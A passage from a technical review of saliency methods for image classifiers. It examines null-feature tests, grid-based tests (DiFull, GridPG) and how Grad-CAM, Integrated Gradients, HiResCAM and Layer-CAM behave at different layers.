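For example, suppose class $a$ scores 2 on plain noise and 12 with $f_a$ added. Adding $f_{\text{null}}$ must leave these scores at 2 and 12 while raising the score of $b$. If the score of $a$ with both patches were 11 instead of 12, the second term would add 1 to the loss.

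Two patches need only two such conditions, but each further patch doubles the number, so ten would need 512. Khakzar and colleagues acknowledge that adding features makes the optimisation harder, and that balancing the terms is already difficult with two features. They first optimise the patches to excite their classes, and adjust the weights of the terms as the optimisation proceeds.

Optimising the pixels directly tends to get stuck in poor solutions. The test therefore uses a technique from *Deep Image Prior* (2018), in which a convolutional network with random initial weights generates the image and the optimiser adjusts its weights instead of the pixels. Even before training, such a network tends to produce some of the simple regularities of natural images, so the patches look somewhat like the classes they excite. The test doesn't require this resemblance, but restricting the search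 to images of this kind makes good solutions easier to find.

During optimisation the patches move around the image, so that their effect doesn't depend on one position. Optimisation stops when the effects of removing them are within a set threshold. Khakzar and colleagues generated 1,000 images for the null-feature test, with randomly chosen classes, and averaged the results.

### Two tests of class sensitivity

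The double-feature test also uses two patches. One drives class $a$, the other drives class $b$, and removing either from the complete image must leave the other class's score unchanged. When the user asks about $b$ instead of $a$, the heat should move from $f_a$ to $f_b$. Let $S_a(p)$ and $S_b(p)$ be the values of the two heat maps, $S_a$ and $S_b$, at pixel $p$. The score is

$$\frac{\displaystyle\sum_{p \,\in\, f_a,\, f_b} \min\big(S_a(p),\, S_b(p)\big)}{\displaystyle\sum_{p \,\in\, f_a} S_a(p) \;+\; \sum_{p \,\in\, f_b} S_b(p)}.$$

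The numerator is the sum, over all pixels in both patches, of the smaller of the two heat values. Identical maps score 1, and maps that share no heat score 0. If each class's map has a total heat of 4 on its own patch and 1 on the other, spread evenly within each patch, the score is $(1+1)/(4+4) = 0.25$.

This test does not check what happens when one patch appears alone. $f_a$ might still raise the score of $b$ when it is the only patch in the image. It would then not be null for $b$ under the strict definition, and a small amount of heat on it would be correct.

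The single-feature test closes this gap by using one patch that drives $a$ and is null for $b$. For each map, the researchers compare the average heat inside the patch with the average outside it, then correlate the values for $a$ with those for $b$. A high correlation is supposed to mean that the method highlights the patch for both classes.

### How nine methods compare

Besides Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, IBA and Integrated Gradients, the comparison includes five methods that produce pixel-level maps or masks. "Gradient" is the plain gradient of the class score with respect to each pixel. Guided Backpropagation lets only positive gradients pass backwards through ReLUs. FullGrad combines gradients and biases from all layers, and DeepSHAP approximates Shapley values by backpropagation. Extremal Perturbation searches for the smallest region that preserves the prediction. Lower values are better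 in every column.

| Method | Null feature | Double feature | Single feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremal Perturbation | 0.047 | 0.039 | 0.759 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.135 | 0.176 | 0.050 |
| IBA | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.295 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.452 | 0.469 | 0.845 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.534 | 0.344 | 0.759 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.704 | 0.555 | 0.979 |
| Gradient | 0.835 | 0.469 | 0.684 |
| FullGrad | 1.00 | 0.931 | 0.951 |
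| DeepSHAP | 1.03 | 0.507 | 0.934 |

Grad-CAM is the only method with a low score in all three tests. IBA comes next, but these are its scores at stage 4. It is usually applied at stage 2 of a ResNet-50, where it does worse on the first two measures.

The result for Integrated Gradients does not contradict the axioms that single out the method. Those axioms, listed in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), include only the weaker Sensitivity(b), which covers features on which the function does not depend at all. The network does depend on the pixels of a null patch, although it gives the same score for the finished patch and for the noise that the patch replaced.

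Integrated Gradients can satisfy its proven axioms and still give a null feature a non-zero share, as a small function shows. Let $A$ and $N$ be the two patches, with 0 for noise and 1 for the finished patch, and let $f = A + 4AN(1-N)$. The output equals $A$ whenever $N$ is 0 or 1, so $N$ is null. But Integrated Gradients raises both variables together from 0 to 1, passing through intermediate values at which $N$ matters. It assigns $\tfrac{5}{3}$ to $A$ and $-\tfrac{2}{3}$ to $N$, which sum to 1 as conservation requires. Its score of 0.534 is therefore compatible with the method's proofs.

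FullGrad's poor results are an indirect hint about depth. Khakzar and colleagues suspect that gradients from early layers cause them, but they did not test FullGrad without those layers.

A fourth test used two patches that were each sufficient for the same class score, and measured the correlation between the heat assigned to each. A high value is better, because both patches should be highlighted. Extremal Perturbation scored −0.680 and IBA −0.223, which fits their tendency to keep one sufficient feature and discard the other. Grad-CAM scored 0.243. Guided Backpropagation scored highest, at 0.703, but Khakzar and colleagues warn against reading this as fairness, since the method also highlights null patches.

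### What the null-feature score measures

The formula for the null-feature score is unclear. The paper prints it as

$$\frac{\sum_{f_a} S_a}{\sum_{S_a} S_a}$$

and describes it as the contribution assigned to the null feature relative to the total. But the numerator adds up the heat in $f_a$, the patch that drives the class, where a high value would be good. This is presumably a misprint for $f_{\text{null}}$.

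The denominator is a bigger problem. If it is the total heat of the map, FullGrad's score of 1.00 means that all of its heat falls on the null patch and none on the patch that drives the class. That is hard to believe, because FullGrad produces nearly the same map for either class. DeepSHAP's score of 1.03 doesn't by itself rule out this denominator, since DeepSHAP assigns negative values, which can push the ratio above 1.

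The numbers make more sense if the score is the heat in the null patch divided by the heat in the contributing patch. FullGrad would then give the two patches equal heat. Khakzar and colleagues also write that the metric measures only the generated features and uses the background only for scaling. Khakzar reprints the formula unchanged in the thesis, so this reading remains an inference.

On this reading, IBA's 0.211 means that about 17 per cent of the heat in the two patches falls on the null patch. For Grad-CAM++ the share is 31 per cent, and an even split would be 50 per cent. These conversions treat the average ratio as if it came from a single image. The ranking of methods and stages is the same on either reading.

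### Results at each stage

Khakzar and colleagues repeated the three tests for IBA and Grad-CAM++ at each stage. Lower is again better.

| Method and test | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBA, null feature | 0.315 | 0.311 | 0.201 | 0.211 |
| IBA, double feature | 0.327 | 0.337 | 0.207 | 0.191 |
| IBA, single feature | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.158 | 0.295 |
| Grad-CAM++, null feature | 0.827 | 0.906 | 0.815 | 0.453 |
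| Grad-CAM++, double feature | 0.977 | 0.948 | 0.899 | 0.469 |
| Grad-CAM++, single feature | 0.979 | 0.823 | 0.761 | 0.845 |

They concluded that the methods comply with the axioms "only if they are applied to the final layer". This is two claims: the methods comply at stage 4, and they fail everywhere else.

The table doesn't support the first claim. The null-feature axiom requires zero attribution, but Grad-CAM++ scores 0.453 at stage 4. Its single-feature score of 0.845 is also poor, and worse than at stages 2 and 3. Even good scores would not have proved that the method satisfies the axioms, because, as Khakzar writes in the thesis, the design can only reveal violations.

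The second claim fits Grad-CAM++ better than IBA. Between stages 3 and 4, the null-feature score of Grad-CAM++ falls by 44 per cent and its double-feature score by 48 per cent. At stage 1, its double-feature score is 0.977, so the maps for the two classes are almost identical within the patches. One would expect this if the method largely reduces to a sum of all channels in early layers.

For IBA, the improvement comes one stage earlier, between stages 2 and 3, where all three scores fall by 33 to 39 per cent. Stage 3 is slightly better than stage 4 on null features, slightly worse in the double-feature test and much better in the single-feature test. A user who wants a sharper map could therefore choose stage 3, which has four times as many cells as stage 4, without a clear loss on these measures.

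Stage 4 has the best score in three of the table's six rows, and stage 3 has the best score in the other three. Only the double-feature score for Grad-CAM++ improves at every step towards the final layer.

The choice of method matters more than the choice of stage. In each test, IBA's worst score is better than Grad-CAM++'s best: 0.315 against 0.453 for null features, 0.337 against 0.469 for double features, and 0.295 against 0.761 for single features.

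The table by stage does not include plain Grad-CAM, so the experiment does not measure how depth affects it. Grad-CAM's good results in the main comparison do not show how it would perform at stages 1 to 3, and neither do the poor results of Grad-CAM++. Grad-CAM keeps negative gradients, so it avoids the main problem of Grad-CAM++, but its averaging can still assign heat to null cells. The experiment also does not measure the effect of depth on HiResCAM, which does not average.

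### The ideal score is not exactly zero

The null patches are only approximately null. Across 1,000 samples, removing them changed the output by an average of 7.1 per cent in the null-feature and double-feature tests and 6.5 per cent in the single-feature test. If all of that change were a positive contribution, a correct explanation would give the null patch roughly 0.07 times the heat of the contributing patch. That could account for about half of Grad-CAM's score of 0.135 and a third of IBA's 0.211 at stage 4, but only a sixth of Grad-CAM++'s 0.453, and it cannot explain scores of 0.8 or 0.9.

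Another small discrepancy comes from the baseline. A patch is null in this test if replacing it with noise leaves the class score unchanged, whereas Grad-CAM's proof at the final layer compares each cell with a cell of zero activations. Suppose a patch-sized area of noise contributes 0.5 to the class score and $f_a$ contributes 10. Ignoring overlap between cells, the null patch must also contribute 0.5, or replacing it with noise would change the score. Grad-CAM correctly gives it 0.5, but this makes the ratio 0.5/10 = 0.05 instead of 0.

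### A null patch can contain parts that matter

The test treats each patch as a single feature, while the methods assign heat to many cells within it. Khakzar notes in the thesis that the Shapley value of a group of pixels is a different quantity from the sum of the pixels' individual Shapley values. Removing any one pixel of a cat may leave the network's output unchanged, although removing the whole cat changes it.

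If the left half of a patch adds 3 to the class score and the right half subtracts 3, the whole patch is null, although neither half is. A correct map assigns 3 to the left half and −3 to the right. Grad-CAM's final ReLU removes the −3, and the test counts the remaining 3 as heat on a null feature.

The optimisation may well produce such patches. A pattern that strongly raises the score of class $b$ will often change the score of $a$ too, and one way to cancel this change is to add a pattern with the opposite effect on $a$. Such patches would also put Grad-CAM++ at a particular disadvantage, because it removes the negative contributions that offset the positive ones.

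Cancellation could make earlier stages look worse even if a method gave every cell its correct value. One cell at stage 4 covers the same area as 64 cells at stage 1. Opposite contributions that cancel inside the large cell can fall into separate small cells, where the ReLU removes the negative ones and leaves the positive ones. Summing the signed values over the whole patch before applying the ReLU would avoid this, but it isn't possible for IBA, whose bit values are never negative.

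IBA can separate opposite contributions even within one cell, because each channel has its own noise level. In the null patch, it may preserve the channels that support class $a$ and replace with noise those that oppose it. IBA then assigns the patch some bits, although the patch as a whole has no effect. Part of IBA's score may therefore reflect this property, which IBA has at every stage, rather than an error in estimating information.

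### Why the null patch is easier for IBA

The patches are null for the class score, but they strongly raise the score of $b$. IBA is optimized to preserve the class probability, so it tends to discard evidence for other classes, including these patches.

Replacing the null patch with noise therefore both saves information and makes class $a$ more likely. If the patch excited no class, replacing it would only save information. The test may favor IBA over Grad-CAM, which explains the class score directly. This advantage exists at all four stages, so it affects the comparison between methods more than the comparison between depths.

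### Problems with the class-sensitivity scores

Noise can improve the double-feature score without making a method more sensitive to the class. If each pixel in both maps is independently set to 0 or 1 with equal probability, about half of the pixels in each map are 1 and about a quarter are 1 in both, so the score is about 0.5. The plain gradient (0.469) and DeepSHAP (0.507) score close to this value, so their scores could reflect pixel-level noise as much as a real shift of heat between the patches.

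This makes the result for Grad-CAM++ at stage 1 more convincing. It scored 0.977 even though maps from early layers tend to be noisier, and unrelated noise would have lowered the score.

The single-feature score has a different weakness. It is a correlation, so it ignores the overall level. Suppose that in three images the patch is 10, 20 and 30 times as hot as the background for class $a$, and 1, 2 and 3 times as hot for class $b$. The correlation is 1, although the maps for $b$ highlight the patch far less. Conversely, a method that always highlights the patch strongly for both classes can score near 0 if the amounts for the two classes vary independently from image to image.

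Khakzar and colleagues report that IBA identifies the same patch for both classes when only one patch is present, yet its score at stage 4 is only 0.295. So its lower score of 0.158 at stage 3 is not strong evidence that its maps there are more sensitive to the class.

### Noise backgrounds, coarse maps and missing error bars

Networks trained on photographs rarely receive inputs like these, with two brightly patterned patches on random noise. Khakzar and colleagues reply that an attribution method should identify the contributions in any input, however unusual. A single counterexample is enough to show that a method violates an axiom, so their reply justifies using such inputs to find violations. It is less convincing as support for recommending a layer, because that recommendation depends on the average size of the errors, which could differ for photographs.

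IBA may be especially sensitive to unusual images, because it assigns more bits to activations far from their normal values. Patches optimised to excite the network probably produce many such activations. The experiment doesn't measure this effect, which could vary from stage to stage.

Coarse maps affect the comparison in the opposite direction from the trend for Grad-CAM++. At stage 4, interpolation spreads heat furthest and receptive fields are widest, so cells above the null patch can also respond to the contributing patch. Khakzar and colleagues suggest that low resolution may explain the heat Grad-CAM assigned to null patches. The paper does not state the patch size, the distance between the patches or the depth of the ResNet, so readers cannot estimate how much heat crosses between the patches.

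This handicap should make stage 4 look worse than it is. The improvement of Grad-CAM++ at stage 4 is therefore unlikely to be an artefact of map size, and may be larger than measured. For IBA, the near tie between stages 3 and 4 is ambiguous, because stage 4 might be more accurate for cells but lose that advantage when the map is enlarged to image size. The two stages would still be about equally good for someone looking at the enlarged map.

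The tables have no error bars, so small differences mean little. IBA's null-feature scores of 0.201 and 0.211 are best treated as a tie, as are its double-feature scores of 0.207 and 0.191. For the single-feature test, one can roughly estimate the standard error from the size of the correlation and the number of images. With 1,000 independent images, it is about 0.03 for IBA at each stage. The difference between 0.158 and 0.295 is then more than three times its standard error, while the difference between stages 1 and 2 could easily be due to chance. These standard errors would be too small if a few images with almost no heat in the background produced extreme values.

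Khakzar proposes extending the framework to other axioms, such as conservation, but expects this to require more complicated optimisation. *AttributionLab* (2023) also tests attribution methods under controlled conditions. Taimeskhanov and colleagues built a masked VGG-16 in which fixed zero weights cut part of the image off from the output, so it does not rely on approximate null features. However, they measured only the last convolutional layer, so their results cannot replace the comparison between stages.

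## A test with disconnected image grids: comparing methods at the same layer

Khakzar and colleagues' null patches are only approximately null, and their comparison of stages leaves out plain Grad-CAM. Rao and colleagues avoided both problems. They placed four ordinary photographs in a 2 × 2 composite and, in the strictest version, disconnected three of them from the class score. They then ran eleven attribution methods on the composites, all at the same layers.

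### Three ways to connect four photographs

GridPG, short for Grid Pointing Game, is an older test that Rao and colleagues adopted. The network processes the composite as one large image, and each photograph shows a different class. A map for one class should put its heat on the photograph of that class. The score for photograph $x_i$ is

$$L_i = \frac{\sum_{p \in x_i} A^+(p)}{\sum_{j=1}^{4} \sum_{p \in x_j} A^+(p)},$$

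where $A^+(p)$ is the positive attribution at pixel $p$. A perfect map scores 1, and a uniform map scores 0.25. Negative attributions don't count, and a map with no positive values scores 0.

In GridPG, every photograph can influence every class score. One composite had dogs of two breeds in opposite corners, and covering parts of one dog changed the score for the other dog's breed. In a heatmap for that score, heat on the first dog is therefore correct, even though it lowers $L_i$.

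DiFull (for "fully disconnected") rules this out. Each photograph passes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own copy of the head, so its class score is the one the network would give to that photograph alone. The other three photographs are therefore null features for that score. The network requires no retraining, unlike the masked VGG-16 that Taimeskhanov and colleagues built.

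DiPart lies between the two. The convolutional layers process the whole composite, but each photograph has its own head, which uses only the cells above that photograph. The receptive fields of those cells extend into the neighbouring photographs, so pixels just across the border can still affect the head's output.

### Networks, layers and methods

Rao and colleagues used VGG11 and ResNet18, two relatively small networks trained on ImageNet. They chose only photographs that the network classified with at least 0.99 confidence, so each photograph should contain strong evidence for its own class and little for others. For each test, they computed 2,000 maps per method, using 500 composites for GridPG and 1,000 each for DiFull and DiPart.

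In DiFull and DiPart, the bottom-right photograph shows the same class as the top-left one. A method that highlights anything resembling the class, whether or not the score depends on it, will highlight both. Khakzar and colleagues' null patches activated a different class, so their test could not detect this error.

The target layers were the input image, a middle layer and the final layer. The middle layer was the fifth of eight convolutional layers in VGG11 and the end of stage 2 in ResNet18. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) extended the comparison to seven networks, including VGG19 and ResNet152, and to layers at every depth.

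Input times gradient, one of the methods, is gradient times activation with the target layer's activations as the input. Occlusion slides a blank square across the input and records how the score changes. RISE covers random parts of the input many times and gives more heat to the parts that were visible when the score was high. Rao and colleagues plot most scores instead of listing them. In words, the main results are:

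| Method | DiFull, image | DiFull, final layer | GridPG, image | GridPG, final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Very poor | Heat on both copies of the class | Median below 0.25 | Good |
| Grad-CAM++, Ablation-CAM, Score-CAM | Very poor | Heat on both copies of the class | Median below 0.25 | Mixed |
| Layer-CAM | Perfect | Near perfect | Weak and noisy | Mixed |
| Input times gradient, Integrated Gradients | Perfect | Near perfect | Close to uniform | Good |
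| Occlusion | Near perfect | Slightly lower | Mixed | Good |
| RISE | Poor | Poor | Mixed | Mixed |

The trends were similar on CIFAR10, a set of much smaller pictures, including in composites of nine photographs, where a uniform map scores 0.11.

### Why Grad-CAM highlights a disconnected photograph

Suppose a channel at the final layer responds equally to the class in the top-left and bottom-right photographs, and not at all elsewhere. For the top-left head, the gradient is $g$ at every cell covering the top-left photograph and 0 at all other cells. Grad-CAM averages these gradients to $g/4$ and applies that weight to the whole grid. The map therefore gives both photographs equal attribution and scores 0.5, although the bottom-right photograph cannot affect the class score.

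This is the same error that arises when averaging discards the covariance. Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Ablation-CAM and Score-CAM all use one weight per channel, and all did worse on DiFull than on GridPG at the final layer. Layer-CAM avoids the problem by giving each cell its own weight. Input times gradient and Integrated Gradients also avoid it, because the gradient is zero throughout a disconnected photograph. Their small losses at inner layers come from upsampling, which spreads the heatmap across the borders.

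The proof that Grad-CAM satisfies the null-feature axiom at the final layer requires the head to average over the whole grid. DiFull replaces this average with four local ones, so the ResNet18 result does not contradict the proof. Grad-CAM does not make this error on an ordinary ResNet18. The error matters for networks whose heads treat positions differently, such as VGG. Rao and colleagues also mention models that learn to base their decision on a fixed region of the image.

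At earlier layers, Grad-CAM and its relatives put heat on all four photographs in DiFull, including those of other classes. Pooling allows heat on the disconnected photographs at any layer, but at the final layer many channels respond mainly to certain classes, which limits the heat to the matching copy. An early channel that responds to edges does so in every photograph. If the target layer is the image itself, Grad-CAM has only three weights, one per colour channel, and its map can be little more than a tinted copy of the composite.

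Methods that don't pool gradients can also put heat on null features. RISE, which uses no gradients, credits a pixel in a disconnected photograph whenever a random mask leaves it visible together with important pixels. These coincidences did not average out over the 1,000 masks used for each map. Occlusion has a milder version of the problem. At the final layer of ResNet18, its square is 5 cells wide and each photograph covers only 7 × 7 cells, so a square that straddles a border also credits cells on the disconnected side.

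In DiPart, nearly all methods scored about the same as in DiFull. The exceptions were Layer-CAM and the plain gradient methods, whose scores fell as the target layer moved towards the image. The extra attribution lay in a narrow strip around the connected photograph, where pixels do influence the class score, so it is not an error.

### What a perfect DiFull score leaves open

DiFull checks only which photograph receives the attribution, not where in the photograph it falls. At the final layer of ResNet18, the plain gradient is the same at every connected cell and zero elsewhere. Its map therefore covers the right photograph evenly and scores almost perfectly, but shows nothing about the object. For this reason, Rao and colleagues treat a good score as necessary but not sufficient for a method to be faithful.

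A good score may also depend on how the network is built. The 2023 extension added layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score backwards through the network, dividing each unit's share among the units that fed into it. In convolutional layers, the study's main version of LRP passes shares only to units with a positive contribution. This version scored highly on both GridPG and DiFull at all depths.

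Rao and colleagues then added a layer to the DiFull network without changing its output. One new unit sums all activations from the disconnected photographs, another computes the negative of that sum, and the two cancel in the next layer. If the connected photograph contributes 3 and the disconnected activations sum to 30, the output is still $3 + 30 - 30 = 3$, but the positive-only rule gives the disconnected photographs 30 of every 33 units of relevance. In their VGG19 demonstration, nearly all the relevance moved to the disconnected photographs.

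Input times gradient also passes this version of the test, because the gradients through the two new units cancel. Its result follows from the mathematics of gradients and so holds for any network, while LRP's result holds only for networks without such cancelling paths.

### Noisy maps that respect the axiom

On GridPG, input times gradient and Integrated Gradients applied to the image were nearly as likely to put positive heat on a wrong photograph as on the right one. Both scored perfectly on DiFull, so methods applied at an early layer can localise poorly without violating the null-feature axiom between photographs.

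Some of the poor localisation comes from the scoring formula, which discards negative attributions. Suppose the pixels of the correct photograph contribute 5, −4, 5 and −4, and those of a wrong one contribute 4, −5, 4 and −5. The totals, 2 and −2, favour the correct photograph. But the positive values alone add up to 10 and 8, so the correct photograph scores only 56 per cent. Individual attributions can therefore be consistent with the network's calculation even when the map looks like noise.

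Grad-CAM and its relatives fail for a different reason, which is that their maps hardly depend on the class at early layers. If a method gives the same map for all four classes, the four scores of a composite add up to 1 and average 0.25. A photograph with strong edges might get 0.55 of the heat and the others 0.15 each, so the median score is 0.15. A median below 0.25 therefore doesn't mean that the method directs heat away from the correct photograph.

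Across the seven networks in the extension, the average GridPG scores of input times gradient and Integrated Gradients rose steadily from the image to the final layer. Grad-CAM and Ablation-CAM scored poorly until close to the final layer. Khakzar and colleagues found a similar late improvement for Grad-CAM++.

LRP can localise well at every depth if it gives enough extra weight to positive contributions, which a setting called $\gamma$ controls. Values up to 0.01 localised poorly, especially at the image, while values of 0.1 and above did well at every depth. Rao and colleagues argue that favouring positive contributions preserves the signs found at the final layer as LRP works backwards. The map at the image is then largely the final layer's explanation at a higher resolution, and it leaves out negative evidence from the layers in between.

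GridPG scores also depend on the network's head. *How to Probe* (Gairola, Böhle and colleagues, 2025) compared two linear heads that differ only by a set of weights added equally to every class, which leaves all probabilities unchanged. LRP maps for the same class scored 65.7 per cent with one head and 11.9 per cent with the other. A low GridPG score may therefore reflect evidence that all classes share. In DiFull, adding such weights cannot make a plain gradient method highlight a disconnected photograph, because the gradient there remains zero.

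Training the head with a loss computed separately for each class removes this freedom. For one ResNet-50, it raised LRP's GridPG score from 52 to 92 per cent. Gairola and colleagues found no consistent improvement for Grad-CAM or input times gradient on conventional networks.

### Differences shrink at a common layer

Published comparisons usually apply Grad-CAM to the final layer and gradient methods to the image, where localisation is much harder. When Rao and colleagues applied both to the final layer, input times gradient and Integrated Gradients localised about as well as Grad-CAM. The scores of these three methods and Occlusion were strongly correlated across maps, so they tended to localise well or poorly on the same photographs.

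For ResNet18, most of this agreement follows from the proof for the final layer, where Grad-CAM before the ReLU, input times gradient, and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline all give the same map. Rao and colleagues say it is hard to tell whether heat on a wrong photograph is an error of the method or something the network uses. But at the final layer of a ResNet, these maps give each cell's exact contribution, so such heat must come from the network or from the imperfect match between cells and pixels.

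The agreement on VGG11 is more informative, but GridPG may make Grad-CAM look better than it is there. VGG11's head is built for a single photograph, so Rao and colleagues slide it over 64 overlapping windows of the composite and average the results. A cell near the centre lies in 49 of these windows and has a different set of weights in each. Its gradient is an average over all of them, which should reduce the differences between positions that cause Grad-CAM's errors on a single photograph.

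Rao and colleagues conclude that input times gradient or Integrated Gradients at the final layer can replace Grad-CAM when a coarse map is enough. At that layer, both methods localise well and keep heat out of disconnected regions.

### Smoothing the noise at the image

If positive and negative contributions largely cancel within a region, averaging them before discarding the negative ones should recover the region's net effect. Rao and colleagues did this by blurring finished maps with a bell curve. A blur of width $K$ pixels has a standard deviation of $K/4$. They then compared the GridPG scores of the blurred maps, computed at the image, with those of Grad-CAM at the final layer. The rank correlations between the two sets of scores were:

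| Method and network | No blur | $K=33$ | $K=65$ | $K=129$ | $K=257$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, VGG11 | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Integrated Gradients, ResNet18 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Input times gradient, VGG11 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| Input times gradient, ResNet18 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.05 |

On VGG11, blurred Integrated Gradients localised as well as final-layer Grad-CAM, and better at $K = 257$, even though Integrated Gradients explained the whole network. The correlations are based on scores, so they don't prove that the maps highlight the same pixels, but the published examples look alike. In the extension's larger networks, the correlation for Integrated Gradients rose from 0.30 to 0.78 on VGG19 and from 0.16 to 0.48 on ResNet152.

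Blurring hardly helped input times gradient on ResNet18. Rao and colleagues suspected batch normalisation, which ResNet18 has and the standard VGG11 lacks. Batch normalisation centres each channel around zero, so the sign of an activation no longer shows whether it supports the class, and much of the evidence ends up in the biases, which input times gradient leaves out. When they tested a VGG11 with batch normalisation, blurring again gave no systematic improvement. Integrated Gradients still benefits from blurring, possibly because its attributions add up to the change in class score from the baseline, whatever the biases are.

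Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, trace part of the noise to max pooling and to filters that move more than one cell at a time. Max pooling sends the whole gradient to the largest activation in each small window and none to its neighbours, which creates a checkerboard pattern. They removed fine detail from the gradient before multiplying it by the input, then measured how quickly the class probability rose or fell as they added or removed pixels in order of attribution. On a ResNet50, the score for Integrated Gradients rose from 0.24 to 0.31, which equals Grad-CAM's score.

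Input times gradient also improved in that test, from 0.20 to 0.26, even though the network uses batch normalisation. The two studies use different measures, so this does not refute Rao and colleagues' explanation. Muzellec and colleagues also found that filtering the gradient worked better than filtering the finished map, which may account for some of the difference.

Attributions computed at the input image are noisy for vision transformers as well as convolutional networks. In *DAVE*, Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026) report GridPG scores on four vision transformers of 30 to 33 per cent for input times gradient and 32 to 40 per cent for Integrated Gradients. Their method reached 51 to 66 per cent, partly by averaging over slightly rotated and noisy copies of the image. They describe the score as checking where the single highest value falls, so these figures may not be directly comparable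 with Rao and colleagues' results.

Blurring removes much of the detail that leads people to use earlier layers. At $K = 129$, the blur's standard deviation is about 32 pixels, the width of one cell at a ResNet's final layer. Rao and colleagues describe the blurred maps as somewhat coarser than Grad-CAM's. Blurring also spreads heat into disconnected photographs. If all the heat is initially spread evenly over the correct photograph, about 89 per cent of the heat in the composite remains in that photograph after blurring with $K = 129$, and about 78 per cent with $K = 257$.

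## Grad-CAM variants made for earlier layers

Several Grad-CAM variants are meant to keep the detail that blurring removes. They weight each cell separately or replace the gradient with another measure of influence. The newest combine maps from several layers.

The evidence for these variants varies in strength. A proof holds for every image, but only for the axiom and layers it covers. Scores from localisation or deletion tests may not reflect whether the axioms hold. Sharp maps on a few photographs provide no evidence about how a variant treats null features.

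Some null cells are unused. The head's output never depends on them, so the gradient there is always zero, and Sensitivity(b) is enough to guarantee them zero heat. Other null cells are used, but their effects cancel when they are removed. Only the stricter null-feature axiom covers these.

### HiResCAM and its guarantee

HiResCAM drops the averaging and adds up gradient times activation over the channels:

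$$L^c_{ij} = \sum_k \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\, A^k_{ij}.$$

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, proved that this map is exact at the last convolutional layer of any network that ends in one fully connected layer. Such a layer may have a separate weight for every position, so that

$$y^c = \sum_k \sum_{i,j} w^{c,k}_{ij} A^k_{ij} + b^c.$$

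The gradient is then the weight, and each cell's value is the amount it adds to the class score. The null-feature axiom holds, and the values sum to the score minus the bias. For a ResNet, pooling makes the weights equal, so Grad-CAM gives the same map. The method improves on Grad-CAM for networks that flatten their last grid into a single linear layer. VGG-16 has three dense layers, so the proof does not cover it.

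The proof doesn't cover earlier layers either. Draelos and Carin say so, and they knew of no gradient method with such a guarantee for every architecture and layer. They recommend HiResCAM only where the proof applies.

With a nonlinear head, HiResCAM can give a null cell a nonzero value, because the gradient describes the head only near the current activations. Take a head with one cell, $f = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(A - 1) - A$, at $A = 2$. The output is 0 both there and at $A = 0$, so the cell is null. But the slope at 2 is 1, so HiResCAM gives the cell a value of 2. The weaker guarantee that unused cells get zero still holds at every layer.

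Draelos and Carin compared the two methods on PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of photographs with outlined objects in 20 categories. They used versions of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 that end in one fully connected layer without pooling. Grad-CAM's average distance from the cells' true contributions ranged from 0.63 to 3.03, depending on the category and the network. HiResCAM's distance was 0, which the proof already guaranteed.

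Grad-CAM did better than HiResCAM on overlap with the object and on appearance. On the ResNet, its maps overlapped the object outlines by 31.8 per cent, against 29.1 per cent for HiResCAM's. Crowd workers compared 250 pairs of maps, and for most categories they more often judged Grad-CAM's to be larger, smoother and more focused on the object. For dogs, they judged Grad-CAM's map more focused in 53 per cent of answers and HiResCAM's in 26 per cent.

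Draelos and Carin argue that overlap cannot measure correctness, because a network may recognise a train by its tracks. Their results support this argument. On networks for which HiResCAM is provably exact, the incorrect map scored higher on overlap, and human viewers preferred it.

### Layer-CAM and the missing negative gradients

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, in *LayerCAM* (2021), set out to produce reliable maps at different layers and to merge them into one detailed map. Their method also weights each cell separately, but sets negative gradients to zero:

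$$L^c_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\Big) A^k_{ij}\Big).$$

An unused cell has zero gradient, so it gets zero heat at any layer, as in the grid test.

Conservation is a different matter. Split each gradient $g$ into a positive part $g^+$ and a negative part $g^-$, so that $g = g^+ - g^-$. After a ReLU the activations are never negative, and the map's total is

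$$\sum g^+ A = (y^c - \varepsilon) + \sum g^- A,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the bias term and the sums run over all cells and channels. The map's total is therefore too high by the entire evidence against the class. If two channels contribute 10 and −9 at one cell, the cell adds 1 to the score, and Layer-CAM gives it 10.

This also weakens class sensitivity. Suppose the dog score is the negative of the cat score. At the same cell, HiResCAM gives 1 for "cat" and −1 for "dog", while Layer-CAM gives 10 and 9. Layer-CAM's cat and dog maps become more alike as positive and negative contributions get closer to balancing, which they tend to do in early layers.

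*SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the maps depend on the classifier's weights. It replaced the classifier weights in a brain-tumour network with random ones and compared the maps before and after on 60 scans. A map that explains the classifier should change a lot, so the rank correlation between the old and new maps should be low. It was 0.265 for HiResCAM and 0.330 for Grad-CAM, but 0.683 for Grad-CAM++ and 0.920 for Layer-CAM.

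Only the two methods with high correlations discard negative gradients. With random weights, roughly half of the channels have positive weights. When there are many channels, the sum over one half looks much like the sum over any other half, so the map mostly shows where the layer is active.

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues ran Layer-CAM only at the deepest layer, which is not how its designers intended it to be used, so the result does not measure the effect of depth. Layer-CAM put its hottest point inside the tumour on 30.7 per cent of 859 scans, more than any other existing method in the comparison, but its map barely depended on the classifier, which undercuts this good localisation. *Few-Shot Hyperspectral Aphid Detection via FastGAN Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) still describes Layer-CAM as particularly effective for small or subtle features.

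### Relevance-CAM changes the weights but keeps one per channel

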